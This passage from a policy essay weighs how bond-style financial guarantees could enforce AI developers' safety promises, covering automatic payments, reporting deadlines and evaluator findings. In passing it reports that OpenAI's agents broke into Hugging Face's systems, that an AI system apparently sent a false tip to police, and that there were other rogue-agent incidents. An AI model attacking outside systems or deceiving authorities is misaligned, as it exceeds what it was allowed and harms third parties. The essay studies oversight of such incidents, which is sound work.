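### Who declares a breach

In bail, a judge can declare a breach as soon as the defendant fails to appear. A breach by an AI developer can take longer to establish. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court will have to decide what was foreseeable and which safeguards would have been adequate.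 If a guarantor had promised that OpenAI's safeguards would be adequate, nobody could yet say whether it owed anything.

A narrower promise would have been easier to enforce. If OpenAI had posted a bond promising to monitor every reinforcement learning run, METR's finding might have settled whether it had kept that promise without a trial, and an earlier inspection could have done so before any agent reached Hugging Face. But as the uncollected forfeitures in bail show, even an obvious breach produces no money unless an official has the time and motive to collect it.

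The government could instead have the power to demand payment before a dispute is resolved, as the holders of some construction bonds can. This would be quick, but it would let an administration use weak evidence to take $100 million from a developer it disliked. An independent panel that had to rule within, say, 30 days would be a reasonable compromise if it could see unredacted evidence. Its ruling could decide who held the money while a court heard any appeal.

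### Automatic payment

A bond could also pay automatically when a measurable event occurs. This works well for a missed filing date but much less well for incidents that the developer discovers itself, because an automatic charge penalizes the developer for disclosing them, as large damages for near misses would.

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. If OpenAI had owed $10 million for each published case, the total would have been $190 million, and it would surely have published fewer.

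Charging developers more for incidents that outsiders discover would encourage them to report. If a developer owed $10 million for an incident it reported within 72 hours and $100 million for any other, it would do better to report whenever the chance of outside discovery was above 10%. Hugging Face was bound to notice an attack on its own systems, so OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to report it. The false police tip is a harder case, because the police had no obvious way of telling that an AI system had sent it.

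The 72-hour limit would cause disputes about when a developer knew of an incident. OpenAI repaired its internal system on 4 July but connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face later, so its lawyers and the government's would disagree about which date counted. Counting the 72 hours from the incident itself would avoid that dispute and reward developers for better monitoring. But it would also charge the higher rate to some developers that simply did not discover an incident in time, which gives a developer that finds one on the fourth day a reason to hide it. Raising the rate gradually with each day of delay would weaken that incentive.

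Payment could instead depend on an evaluator's published finding. That would be harder to evade, but it might ruin the evaluator's access. Akinai reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Employees would probably be less open if a candid remark could cost their company $100 million. Anthropic also decides what METR must redact, and it would have a new reason to interpret the redaction categories broadly.
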